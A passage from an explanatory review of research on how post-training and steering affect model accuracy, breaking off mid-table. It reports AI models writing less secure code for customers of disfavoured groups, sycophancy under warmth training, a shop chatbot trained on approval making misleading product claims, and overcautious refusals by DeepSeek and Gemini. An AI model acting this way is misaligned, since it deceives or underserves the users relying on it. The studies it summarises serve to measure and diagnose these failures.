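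The model may instead perform worse when an ordinary task involves politics. Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, and it refused. They suspect it did so because of a nearby rock inscription praising Mao Zedong. Users can see a refusal like this, unlike a hidden security flaw in software.

CrowdStrike looked for such flaws in code from DeepSeek-R1. It gave the model 50 programming tasks and changed only the system prompt, which said who the code was for. It used 121 versions of the prompt and ran each combination of task and prompt five times. A language model rated the security of the code. It identified vulnerable code correctly in 91% of 85 cases that a person had also rated.

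The code had serious vulnerabilities 19% of the time when the prompt named no customer, and 27.2% of the time when it mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, but it works out to 43%.

The Tibet figure may be due to chance. Each prompt version produced 250 answers, so if the answers are independent, its gap from the baseline is only about 2.2 times the standard error. Among 120 such comparisons, the largest gap could easily be that large even if the wording had no effect. CrowdStrike also reports that mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet made the code significantly less secure in general. This would be stronger evidence, but CrowdStrike gives no combined rates for these groups.

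CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write bad code. It suggests that training the model to be negative about certain groups may also have made it do worse work for them, an example of emergent misalignment. A version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's answers often showed even stronger effects. This supports an origin in post-training, because DeepSeek had no part in Llama's pretraining.

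A later study, Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026), compared four Chinese models with Claude Opus 4.6. Three of the Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when told it was for a US federal agency, by 130%, 20% and 5%. Refusals left only 1,016 of the 3,389 test runs to score. The study also states that the Chinese models refused every request to build tools directed against China, but no average refusal rate in its chart is above 80%.

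*Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) describes Hirundo's test of Qwen3-Coder, which used a stricter measure. Hirundo had the model build the same web service for different customers, usually 190 times per prompt, and then attacked the finished apps with ready-made exploits. Anoni.net gives the underlying rates.

| Measure | Customer | Rate | Compared with | Rate |
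|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attack succeeded | US defence contractor | 70% | Chinese defence contractor | 59% |
| An attack succeeded, with security instructions in the prompt | US defence contractor | 74% | Neutral customer | 59% |
| Any user could read everyone's private data | Hong Kong democracy group | Nearly half | Neutral customer | About a third |

Luria reports these gaps as relative increases of 19%, 27% and 28%. Hirundo's statistical tests indicate that none is likely to be due to chance. But Hirundo chose this task because it showed the clearest gap in a small sample of 11, so the average gap across programming tasks is probably smaller. The comparison group also changes from one result to the next.

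Hirundo then removed the model's political alignment, and the three gaps were no longer statistically significant. Luria takes this as proof that the weakness is in the weights, which was already clear because Hirundo was running the model itself. It is less clear whether political training caused the weakness, because unlearning an unrelated behaviour might also have narrowed the gaps. Testing that would help settle the question. In another comparison, the modified model still wrote significantly weaker code for the US contractor than for a neutral customer. Hirundo attributes this to the effect shifting from the customer's country to the type of organisation.

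All three companies have a commercial interest in the result. CrowdStrike sells security products, Booz Allen is a contractor to the US government, and Hirundo sells the kind of modification it tested. Their findings agree in direction, which is some evidence that the effect is real, but neither of the later studies repeated CrowdStrike's experiment on R1. An independent group could repeat it fairly easily, because the weights are public and CrowdStrike has published most of its prompt wording.

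## Training for warmth and approval, and its effect on truthfulness

Political answers are hard to grade because people disagree about what a good one would say. Training a model's tone allows a cleaner experiment, because a warm answer and a curt one can contain the same facts. A model that learns only to sound warmer therefore has no obvious reason to make more mistakes.

### Five models trained to sound like a friend

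Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and four open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. For training data, they had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT. They instructed it to write like the user's closest and most supportive friend, expressing empathy and validating the user's feelings but leaving every fact unchanged. The instructions appear in their 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*.

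All five models then made more errors on questions with known answers.

| Test | Subject | Rise in error rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medicine | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Disinfo | Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 4.9 |

Error rates rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points, from original rates that ranged from 4% to 35%. The abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, which is larger than any of these averages and probably describes particular models and conditions.

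The gap between warm and original models also depended on what else the user wrote. It grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned being sad and shrank to 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model. When the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, the gap was 11 points. The original models also tended to agree with users' mistakes, which researchers call sycophancy, but less than the warm models did.

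Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. Warm replies were shorter, but allowing for length reduced the average rise only to 7.0 points. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before. They also did about as well on general knowledge (MMLU) and school arithmetic (GSM8K), except that the smallest, Llama 8B, lost 8.6 points on MMLU.

The most important check was to fine-tune three of the models on the same conversations with cold replies, which were direct, concise and unemotional. The cold models' error rates were between 3 points higher and 13 points lower than the originals', depending on the model and condition. According to the preprint, GPT-4o made the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones. Any factual errors introduced in the first rewriting should therefore appear in both sets, so they can't easily explain the difference between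 the warm and cold models.

Ibrahim and colleagues suspect the cause is in the training text. People who want to seem kind often soften hard truths or tell white lies, so warm wording and agreement tend to occur together. On the persona reading, training a model to imitate a warm speaker also leads it to imitate that speaker's reluctance to contradict anyone. The warm models may then have become more like kind people as they became less accurate, but the study did not compare their errors with people's.

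### Whether warmth did the damage

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, object that the study lacked a control model fine-tuned on the same conversations with unaltered replies. They rebuilt the dataset at about ten times the size and trained three models on it, each with about 8 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy averaged over the three models.

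| Test | Before fine-tuning | After original replies | After warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 76% | 69% | 71% |
| TriviaQA | 56% | 49% | 50% |
| MedQA | 64% | 59% | 59% |

Training on the warm replies lowered scores on these tests no more than training on the original ones. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the loss to a mismatch between the long, casual conversations used in training and the short factual questions in the tests. They also trained models for warmth on a smaller dataset of 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions. This changed the three scores by at most 3 points in any model, though practice on similar questions may have helped.

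This is a serious objection for small models, but it doesn't explain why cold training left much larger models about as accurate as before. Small models may be easier to damage, as Llama 8B's drop in MMLU score suggests. Training a large model on original, warm and cold versions of the same replies would do much to settle the question.

The objection is also weaker on sycophancy. In the test that Shi and colleagues used, their models sided with the user more than 90% of the time before and after fine-tuning, so warmth had little room to raise that rate. They also added emotional remarks to factual questions. TriviaQA scores fell by 4 points in the original Llama and 5 in a warm version, and by 4 points in the original DeepSeek model and 1 in a warm version, so warmth did not consistently make the models more sensitive to emotion. But these tests did not combine emotional remarks with a false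 belief, the condition in which Ibrahim and colleagues found the largest gap.

### A shop assistant rewarded for approval

Developers also reward models directly for pleasing users. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects a chatbot in a simulated online shop. The title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without regard for its truth.

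The customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with an OLED screen, and can see three products and their prices. Only the chatbot can see the list of features. Liang and colleagues trained two small models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, by reinforcement learning to maximise the customer's satisfaction at the end of the conversation. Another language model played the customer.

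They then varied the list's information about the cheapest product and recorded what the chatbot claimed. These are the results for Llama 3 8B.

| What the list says about the feature | Chatbot claims the product has it, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Cramér's V summarises how closely the claims follow the list. The full table has nine cells, because the chatbot can also claim that the feature is absent or that it doesn't know. For each cell, take the number of answers expected if the claims had nothing to do with the list, subtract it from the actual number, square the result and divide by the expected number. The sum over all nine cells is χ², and for n answers

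V = √( χ² / 2n ).

The 2 is the number of categories minus one. V is 0 when the claims don't depend on the list and 1 when the list determines them completely. Before training, χ²/n was about 0.66, which gives V = 0.575. Afterwards it was about 0.145, and V fell to 0.269 because the chatbot mostly said yes regardless of the list. A chatbot that always claimed the opposite of the truth would also score 1, so V measures how strongly claims depend on the truth, not whether they are honest.

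Some of the misleading answers contained no outright lie. One customer insisted on an OLED screen, but the list didn't specify the screen type for two of the televisions. Before training, a model told the customer that the screen type wasn't listed, but after training it suggested that these two could offer "superior picture quality with deeper blacks".

Misleading language also became more common outside the shopping scenarios. In a separate set of 2,400 scenarios covering a hundred kinds of assistant, empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and true but misleading statements each rose by 8 to 10 percentage points.

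### Lost knowledge and unreported knowledge

A model that gives a false answer may have lost the right one, or it may still have the right one and not give it. A user who trusts the answer is equally misled either way, but the difference matters for the argument against steering, which is that the model loses something it learned.

*Machine Bullshit* has some evidence on this. Liang and colleagues asked the chatbot a separate multiple-choice question about each feature and treated the probability it gave to "true" as its belief. They then computed a "Bullshit Index",

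BI = 1 − |r|,

where r is the correlation between these beliefs and the chatbot's claims to the customer. The index rose by 0.285 after training. The trained chatbot often claimed that a product had a feature even when it gave this a low probability. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had not become confused about the truth so much as "uncommitted to reporting it".

That seems right for the shop, but the chatbot had the list of features in its prompt, so there was little for it to forget. The result doesn't show that facts learned in pretraining survive this kind of training. The measure of belief is also an answer from the same model, which training could have changed too.

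The warmth experiments are better evidence about facts from pretraining. The warm models' error rate was 6.8 percentage points higher than the originals' on plain questions, and 12.1 points higher when the user expressed both an emotion and a false belief. What a model has learned can't depend on the user's feelings or beliefs, so the additional 5.3 points must come from how the warm models used their knowledge. The first 6.8 points could come from that or from forgetting, and Shi and colleagues' results suggest that ordinary forgetting accounts for part of them in small models.

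Shi and colleagues also used a test called MASK, which first establishes what a model believes and then checks whether it contradicts that belief under pressure. After warm training on the smaller dataset, the share of honest answers fell from 50% to 27% in Llama, from 31% to 22% in Qwen and from 68% to 55% in DeepSeek, while factual recall hardly changed. This pattern would be expected if the models kept their knowledge but reported it less often. However, the test has only 125 questions and gives erratic results. For example, Qwen's score doubled for no clear reason after fine-tuning on the ordinary conversations.

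Censored Chinese models, which can often still supply facts that they refuse to state, seem to be a similar case.

### Whom a fact-checker believes

Training can also make a model better at telling true claims from false ones while changing how it uses an irrelevant detail. AlDahoul and Zaki had models judge political claims that PolitiFact had already checked, and traced a bias against people in lower-status jobs to the Tülu 3 recipe. Post-training made all six model families better at separating true claims from false ones, including the two that clearly acquired the bias.

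AlDahoul and Zaki measured the bias on a scale where 0.01 is about 0.4 percentage points. In the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, it had risen by 0.012 after training on example answers, by 0.016 after preference training and by 0.021 at the end. They could also see part of the mechanism in OLMo 2 32B. In the base model, the internal direction for a lower-status job pointed partly away from the direction for falsehood, with a cosine of −0.24 (0 would mean the two were unrelated), but this link disappeared after training on example answers.

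The practical effect is tiny, and its direction depends on whether one measures the verdicts or the underlying probabilities. Only about 2% of otherwise identical pairs of posts received different verdicts. These favoured the lower-status poster by 0.9 points overall in the base model and were balanced after training, so the verdicts became more even-handed even though the probabilities had tipped towards suspicion. None of seven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, doubted lower-status posters more.

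Nobody intended this change, and its cause is unclear. AlDahoul and Zaki searched all 866,138 conversations in OLMo 2's example answers and found no single source that paired lower-status jobs with doubting replies.

### A better reward

The damage in the shop may come from a badly chosen reward rather than from steering itself. When customers give their rating before the purchase, the assistant can be rewarded for falsely saying that a product meets their requirement. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this by delaying the rating. A language model simulates what the customer buys and whether it meets the requirement, and the customer gives a rating only after learning the outcome. A false promise then leads to a disappointing purchase and a low rating.

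A study with 200 human participants compared the two kinds of training. Utility is −1 for buying a product without the required feature, 0 for buying nothing and 1 for buying the cheapest product that has the feature.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight away (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
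| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

The participants were at first about equally pleased with the honest chatbot, which was trained on later ratings, and the one trained on immediate ratings. The honest chatbot also improved on tests unrelated to shopping. On a set of hallucination tests, where a higher score is better, it scored 0.50, compared with 0.44 for the original model and 0.43 for the one trained on immediate ratings.

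Both chatbots came from the same model and the same training method, so this is good evidence that the reward caused the damage. The second chatbot also ended up more accurate than the original, which contradicts the claim that steering always reduces accuracy. However, the method needs an outcome that a model can simulate, which is easier for advice about a television than for advice about a marriage.

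A poor reward can't explain the warmth results, because Ibrahim and colleagues didn't use a reward. They suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's replies. Shi and colleagues tried something similar by matching the tone to the subject, with warm replies for emotional support and firm ones for users who were wrong. Llama then resisted the user 9.6% of the time instead of 3.7%, but 9.6% is still very low.

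Current models have the same difficulty. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them on 500 simulated conversations in which a user keeps pressing for agreement or shares something painful. It scored sycophancy separately from coldness, meaning failing to acknowledge what the user had shared or to respect the user's choices. With an ordinary prompt, the models were sycophantic in 26% to 64% of the relevant conversations. The table shows how two of them responded to other prompts.

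| Model | Prompt | Sycophantic | Cold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Put accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Accurate and warm | 24.9% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Ordinary | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Put accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Accurate and warm | 8.2% | At most 0.9% |

The prompt that asked for both removed more than half of the sycophancy without making the models less warm. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote it with their own scoring rules in mind, so it may work less well elsewhere. They also don't think any training method has yet been proven to fix sycophancy. None of these prompts contains facts about the user's problem, so if a general instruction is enough to make a model maintain its position, the model already had what it needed.

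## Equal treatment of groups and accuracy about group differences

Developers also try to make models treat people alike regardless of sex, race or religion. Equal treatment can conflict with accuracy more directly than a warm tone does, because groups differ in some respects, such as the jobs they hold. A model that learns from text learns both these differences and people's prejudices about those groups.

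### Taking gender out of word embeddings

Researchers first tried to separate the two in word embeddings. A word embedding gives each word a vector, or list of numbers, based on which words tend to appear near it, so words with similar meanings get similar vectors. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) studied an embedding with 300 numbers per word, trained on Google News. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". The same arithmetic turns "computer programmer" into "homemaker".

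In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (*Science*, 2017), Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan reproduced a range of biases that psychologists had measured in people by timing their reactions. Some of the associations were also accurate. In a summary on the blog Language Log, they report that the closeness of 50 occupation words to feminine words predicted the share of women among American workers in each job. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017) found that an embedding's gender associations accounted for 46% of the variation in women's share of occupations and followed changes in that share over the decades. The association between "nurse" and women therefore reflects both a fact and a stereotype, which the vector does not separate.

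To remove the association, Bolukbasi and colleagues estimated a gender direction g, a vector of length 1, from pairs such as "he" and "she". For every word that isn't about gender by definition, they subtracted the part that lies along g,

w′ = w − (w·g) g,

and rescaled the result to length 1. Here w·g means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the products, which is also how they measured the similarity of two words. "Mother" and "king" kept their gender.

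Suppose the vectors had only three numbers and the first measured gender, so that g = (1, 0, 0) and negative values are female.

| Word | Original vector | After removing gender | Similarity to "nurse" before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| receptionist | (−0.6, 0.64, 0.48) | (0, 0.8, 0.6) | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| captain | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | (0, 0, 1) | −0.36 | 0 |

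"Nurse" no longer leans towards either gender, but it is still much closer to "receptionist" than to "captain". Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found the same pattern in the real embedding. They took the 500 most male and 500 most female words and had a program sort the altered vectors into two groups by similarity. The groups matched the words' original gender 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before the change and 50% by chance. They concluded that the method mostly hides the bias. Some of the words, such as "breastfeeding", have a real connection with one sex, so the remaining pattern isn't all prejudice.

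The change did not lower scores on standard tests of word similarity. This is only weak evidence against the idea that steering always has a downside, because the change removed so little of the pattern.

### Questions about facts and questions about values

Researchers can check whether pushing a chatbot towards equal treatment makes its answers wrong. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that most fairness tests would miss such errors. Of the 37 tests they reviewed, 32 were based on the idea that any difference in how a model treats groups is a fault.

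Wang and colleagues separate descriptive questions, which have factual answers, from normative ones, whose answers depend on a value. Whether Black workers were overrepresented among social service assistants in 2020 is a descriptive question, and whether employers should make a greater effort to recruit Black management analysts is a normative one. Many existing tests use prompts that are neither, like "The woman worked as". It is unclear whether a good completion should describe the world as it is or as it should be, so Wang and colleagues left such prompts out.

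Their benchmark has eight sets of 2,000 questions each, four descriptive and four normative. The descriptive sets cover religion by country, occupations, American discrimination law and asylum claims. For half the questions in each set, the right answer is to distinguish between two groups, and for the other half it is to treat them alike. For example, a synagogue hiring an executive director may restrict its search to Reform Jews, though employers generally may not select by religion.

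If A is the number of questions in the first half on which the model picks the right group, and F is the number in the second half on which it wrongly picks either group, the two scores are

difference awareness = A / 1,000

contextual awareness = A / (A + F).

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions on which a model should distinguish between groups. A model that makes 600 correct distinctions and 200 false ones scores 0.60 on difference awareness, the share of needed distinctions it makes, and 0.75 on the share of its distinctions that are correct. A model that always treats groups alike scores zero on difference awareness, however well it does on ordinary fairness tests.

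Wang and colleagues tested ten models from 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B scored at least 0.95 on two popular fairness tests but seldom above 0.75 on the new measures. More capable models scored higher on contextual awareness but not on difference awareness.

The researchers then added four prompts that earlier work had proposed for reducing bias, such as a request to be unbiased and avoid stereotypes. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case. Some models that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation now answered that neither sex was. The prompts did tend to help with asylum questions. Wang and colleagues suspect the prompts made the models more willing to grant a claim to one group instead of denying it to both.

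Steering caused these reversals, which are factual errors. They are weak evidence that a model lost knowledge, because it answered correctly without the prompt. One of the four prompts contains a statement that using any protected characteristic is illegal and an instruction to imagine the question without those characteristics. A question about women's share of a job cannot be answered once sex is removed, so the model was partly following instructions. The effect was much smaller on the descriptive sets than on the normative ones, where a lower score means only that the model departed from values Wang and colleagues had chosen. A supporter of the American neutrality order would probably dispute some of those values.

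Unlike these prompts, post-training improved both measures in the five models whose base versions were available. Prompts that encouraged the models to recognise differences raised difference awareness on the normative sets but generally lowered contextual awareness. A general instruction in either direction seems to change how often a model distinguishes between groups more than it improves the model's judgment of when to do so.

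### Google's image generator

Google made this mistake in February 2024, when its Gemini app produced pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings (Gizmodo, 2024). Google stopped the app from generating images of people. The next day Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, explained the mistake in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*.

According to Raghavan, Google tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world, and someone who asks for a picture of football players probably doesn't want them all to be one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan doesn't say how Google tuned the feature, so it is unclear whether this changed the image model itself or only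 the requests sent to it.

The rule of showing a variety of people didn't make a picture of football players less accurate, because the request didn't refer to any particular team. The same rule did harm when the request was for German soldiers in 1943, because that picture had to match historical facts, so Google's error was applying the rule to every request.

Text models can make the same mistake. In January 2025, Wang and colleagues asked Gemini to suggest actors to play the last emperor of China and told it not to rely on stereotypes, and it suggested Benedict Cumberbatch first.

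### Occupations and labour statistics

Most requests fall between the examples of the football players and the soldiers. Someone who asks for a story about an engineer has not specified a gender, but statistics show how many engineers are women. Several studies have compared the characters that models generate with figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, had GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium write over 1.5 million profiles of workers in 41 occupations. The models mostly exaggerated. In the typical occupation, every profile from DeepSeek and Mistral had the same gender. But in 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, the majority was the opposite of the real one, and 20 of those 27 favoured women. Women are 23% of American chefs and were a majority of the chefs in all four models.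 Gemini made 78% of engineers women, when the real figure is 15%, and 85% of software developers, when it is 20%.

The results for race were further from the statistics. White workers were underrepresented by about 31 percentage points on average and Black workers by 9, while Hispanic workers were overrepresented by 17 points and Asian workers by 12. Gemini came closest to the real variety overall, yet 99.9% of its housekeepers were Hispanic, so efforts to show more diversity evidently hadn't corrected that stereotype.

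How bad these errors are depends on what the profiles are for. One could draw a real engineer at random and check whether the model's engineer has the same gender.

| Model's engineers | Chance of a match | Error in women's share |
|---|---|---|
| All men | 85% | 15 points too low |
| 15% women, as in reality | 74.5% | None |
| 78% women, as in Gemini | about 30% | 63 points too high |

A model that makes every engineer a man will guess the gender of an individual engineer correctly as often as possible, but it will misrepresent the profession as a whole. Gemini does badly on both measures. Neither matters much in a short story, where an invented engineer can be a woman without implying anything false. Accuracy would matter to a company that uses thousands of such profiles to represent its customers, as some designers now do. Van der Linden and colleagues treat the labour statistics as a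 description, not an ideal.

Post-training is the usual explanation for why language models write so many female characters. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, had ten models write stories about people in 106 occupations. At least 80% of the main characters were women in 35 occupations and men in only 5. GPT-2 XL, which predates this kind of post-training, made 82% of its characters men. But GPT-2 XL also differs from the newer models in size and training text, so the comparison can't show which difference was responsible.

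In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) made a better comparison by following one model, OLMo 3 7B, through its training. They asked it for stories about workers in 15 occupations without specifying the workers' gender.

| Stage | Odds of a woman, relative to the base model | A 50% chance in the base model becomes |
|---|---|---|
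| Fine-tuning on example answers | 2.31 | 70% |
| Preference training | 2.77 | 73% |
| Rewards a program can check | 3.14 | 76% |

Post-training clearly raised the share of women, but the margins of error are too wide to be sure that the share kept rising after the first stage. The base model needed a differently worded prompt, which could account for part of the first increase. In nearly all of the 84 occupations that Gadhia and colleagues first considered, the base model already made more of its workers women than would be expected from the labour statistics, so post-training moved the model further from those statistics.

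The source of the preference is unclear. Female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones in the example answers, and most of the people those answers described in the chosen occupations were men. Nobody seems to have written the preference into the data deliberately.

The order of the occupations hardly changed. Carpenters and mechanics were still the least likely to be women, and secretaries and nurses the most. In all ten models that Chen and colleagues tested, this order matched people's stereotypes about jobs more closely than the labour statistics. Gonen and Goldberg found something similar in embeddings, where words lost their direct link to gender but kept their positions relative to one another. Post-training seems to have added women to almost every occupation without correcting the order.

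### Activation steering and its side effects

Activation steering is a more targeted method. It is how researchers made a censored Chinese model resume its reasoning about Tiananmen Square, by adding a multiple of a direction v to the model's internal activity h while leaving its weights alone. One way to find such a direction for bias is to average the activity over biased answers and subtract the average over unbiased ones. Researchers can also remove a direction of length 1 altogether, with

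h′ = h − (h·v)v,

which is the formula Bolukbasi and colleagues applied to words.

In Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), researchers added directions to Claude 3 Sonnet's internal activity. They did not need labelled examples, because a technique called dictionary learning had already found millions of directions, known as features, that are active in particular contexts. They chose 29 features related to social bias and politics and varied the multiple they added from −20 to 20. Between −5 and 5, scores on general and medical knowledge hardly changed. Outside that range, the scores fell sharply, and the model sometimes became unusable.

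BBQ is a set of questions used to measure bias, and the questions often lack the information needed to answer them. For example, two people come to a lawyer's office, one with a new briefcase and one in a wheelchair, and the model has to pick who couldn't follow the discussion. In questions like this, the correct answer is that there isn't enough information, and that answer also treats both groups equally.

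Two features, one for neutrality and one for considering multiple perspectives, lowered bias in all nine categories of BBQ at strengths within the safe range. The multiple-perspectives feature did so without making the answers less accurate. At a strength of 5, it reduced age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%, though overall bias fell by only about 3%.

Other features had effects that one would not expect from their labels. Raising a feature for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 increased gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while one about immigration raised it by 3.9%. Anthropic points out that a feature's label describes the text in which the feature is active, which may not match its effect on the answers. People's views on abortion and immigration are also correlated, so this side effect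 resembles the spread of opinions after fine-tuning on economics.

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, looked for such side effects more systematically. They applied five steering methods to three small models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and tested each on 17 datasets. Their measure of side effects, which they call entanglement, is

√( average of (score after − score before)² )

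over all the datasets the steering did not target. If three untargeted scores change by +3, −4 and 0 points, entanglement is about 2.9. Squaring makes improvements count as much as losses, so the number shows how much else changed and not how much damage there was.

Steering against bias had modest effects, below 20% even when it worked, perhaps because the models already did well on these tests. It also changed how often two of the models made things up, but not in a consistent direction. In one set-up, reducing a model's reliance on stereotypes appeared to make it more likely to agree with openly prejudiced statements. Steering barely affected reasoning, with entanglement below 2% whatever the target. A developer who checked only reasoning scores would therefore miss the other side effects, much as arithmetic tests did not detect the effects of fine-tuning on country music.

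By default, Siu and colleagues discarded any direction that changed the model's answers to ordinary requests too much, as measured by KL divergence. Without this check, side effects often more than doubled. This fits the earlier finding that forgetting depends on how far a model moves from its original outputs.

Gains on one test of bias may not carry over to another. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues tuned their directions on BBQ and improved scores there by 12.8% on average, but by only 1% on StereoSet, another test of stereotypes. Much of the improvement may have been specific to the kind of question they tuned on.

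### When a group statistic is the wrong evidence

The case for accuracy about group differences is strongest when the question is about groups. Many decisions are about one person, and a true statistic about a group can make those decisions worse. Bolukbasi and colleagues give the example of a search for computer science PhD students at Carnegie Mellon University. Two students, John and Mary, have web pages identical except for their names. Because the word embedding places computing words closer to male names, a search engine that uses it could rank John's page higher. The pages are equally relevant, so that ranking would be a mistake. Removing the association would make the search engine more accurate, even though most people in the field are men.

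Labour statistics are also limited as evidence about a person. They measure the share of engineers who are women, not how good those women are at engineering, so an employer choosing between two qualified engineers learns nothing about either from the 15% figure.

Group statistics carry some information when little is known about the individual. Suppose 20% of the men and 10% of the women who apply for a job are qualified, and an applicant has a work history that is 99 times as common among qualified people as among unqualified ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the applicant is qualified rises to 96% for a man and 92% for a woman. The gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to 4, and more evidence would shrink it further, but a model that ignores sex still loses a little predictive accuracy. It should ignore sex anyway, because the law generally forbids distinguishing by sex in hiring and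 because a qualified woman should not be rated lower on account of the other women who applied.

This kind of equal treatment doesn't require a model to be wrong about anything. It can state correctly that 15% of engineers are women and still judge two applicants by their work. Medicine is harder, because a patient's group is sometimes relevant to decisions about their care. Wang and colleagues cite research in which clinical algorithms that ignored race were worse at correcting for racial disparities than those that considered it.

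## Whether post-trained models still predict what people do

Social scientists increasingly use language models as stand-ins for people, for example to test a survey before paying anyone to answer it. Nearly all of them use post-trained models. Post-training rewards answers that people approve of, but people often behave in ways they would not approve of in an assistant, such as bluffing, holding grudges and turning down good offers out of spite. Post-training could therefore make a model more helpful but worse at predicting what people do.

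Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested how well 120 pairs of open models predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in four kinds of game. Each pair has a base model and a post-trained model from the same developer.

| Game | What the person decides | Decisions | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
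| Bargaining | Whether to accept a share of a sum that loses value each round | 1,788 | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | Whether to buy from a seller who profits from every sale, good product or bad | 3,180 | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | Whether to accept a price, reject it or trade with someone else | 1,182 | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | Which of two moves to make, for ten rounds | 3,900 | 81 | 13 |
| Total | | 10,050 | 213 | 22 |

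The matrix games were the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player cooperates or defects, and the Battle of the Sexes, in which two players want to make the same choice but prefer different ones.

Shapira and colleagues gave each model the rules and the history of the game up to a decision. They rescaled the probabilities it assigned to the permitted answers, such as "accept" and "reject", so that they added up to one. They scored each model by the correlation between these probabilities and what people did, counting an acceptance as 1 and a rejection as 0. The model with the higher correlation won the comparison.

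The format of the prompt doesn't explain the result. Post-trained models normally receive text with markers for conversation turns, while base models receive plain text. Base models still won 5.0 to 1 when both got plain text and 5.3 to 1 when both got the markers. Rewording the task also made little difference. In bargaining and negotiation, base models won 105 to 3 when the prompt asked what a human participant had decided and 100 to 6 when it described a selfish player. This is some evidence against the persona reading, because such prompts should have brought out a less agreeable character.

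The people in these games played against language models. Shapira and colleagues did not tell participants this in the first three games, and participants in the matrix games knew only that their opponent might be a model. People might have made different decisions against human opponents.

### One bargaining decision

Suppose Alice and Bob have three rounds to divide $100, and the money loses 10% of its value after each round. Alice offers Bob $20, and Bob rejects it. Bob proposes an even split, and Alice rejects that. In the last round, Alice offers $30 with a friendly note about being reasonable. The offer is worth $24.30 in first-round money, and if Bob rejects it, both get nothing. Accepting pays more and is the conciliatory choice, but Bob resents Alice's earlier behaviour and rejects the offer to punish her.

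A post-trained model might give "accept" a probability of 72% and "reject" 8%, with the rest going to other words. Its prediction is then 0.72/0.80 = 0.90. A base model that gives them 36% and 54% predicts 0.40. If people accept 60% of all offers, and each model's average prediction is also 0.60, the decision adds

(0.90 − 0.60) × (0 − 0.60) = −0.18

to the sum behind the post-trained model's correlation, and

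(0.40 − 0.60) × (0 − 0.60) = +0.12

to the base model's.

Overestimating acceptance by the same amount for every offer doesn't lower a model's score on this measure, but misjudging which offers people accept does. In bargaining, predictions from the base version of Llama 3.1 70B had a correlation of 0.39 with people's decisions. For the post-trained version the correlation was −0.27, so it tended to rate acceptance as more likely for the offers that people rejected. The base model wasn't an especially good predictor either, since a correlation of 0.39 accounts for only about 15% of the variation in people's decisions.

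### Where post-trained models predicted better

The result reversed when the players had no history with each other. Shapira and colleagues also tested the models on 2,416 matrix games that people played only once, and on 1,001 choices between two lotteries, such as a 60% chance of $10 and an 80% chance of $7. They then separated the first rounds of the longer games from the later rounds.

| Setting | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
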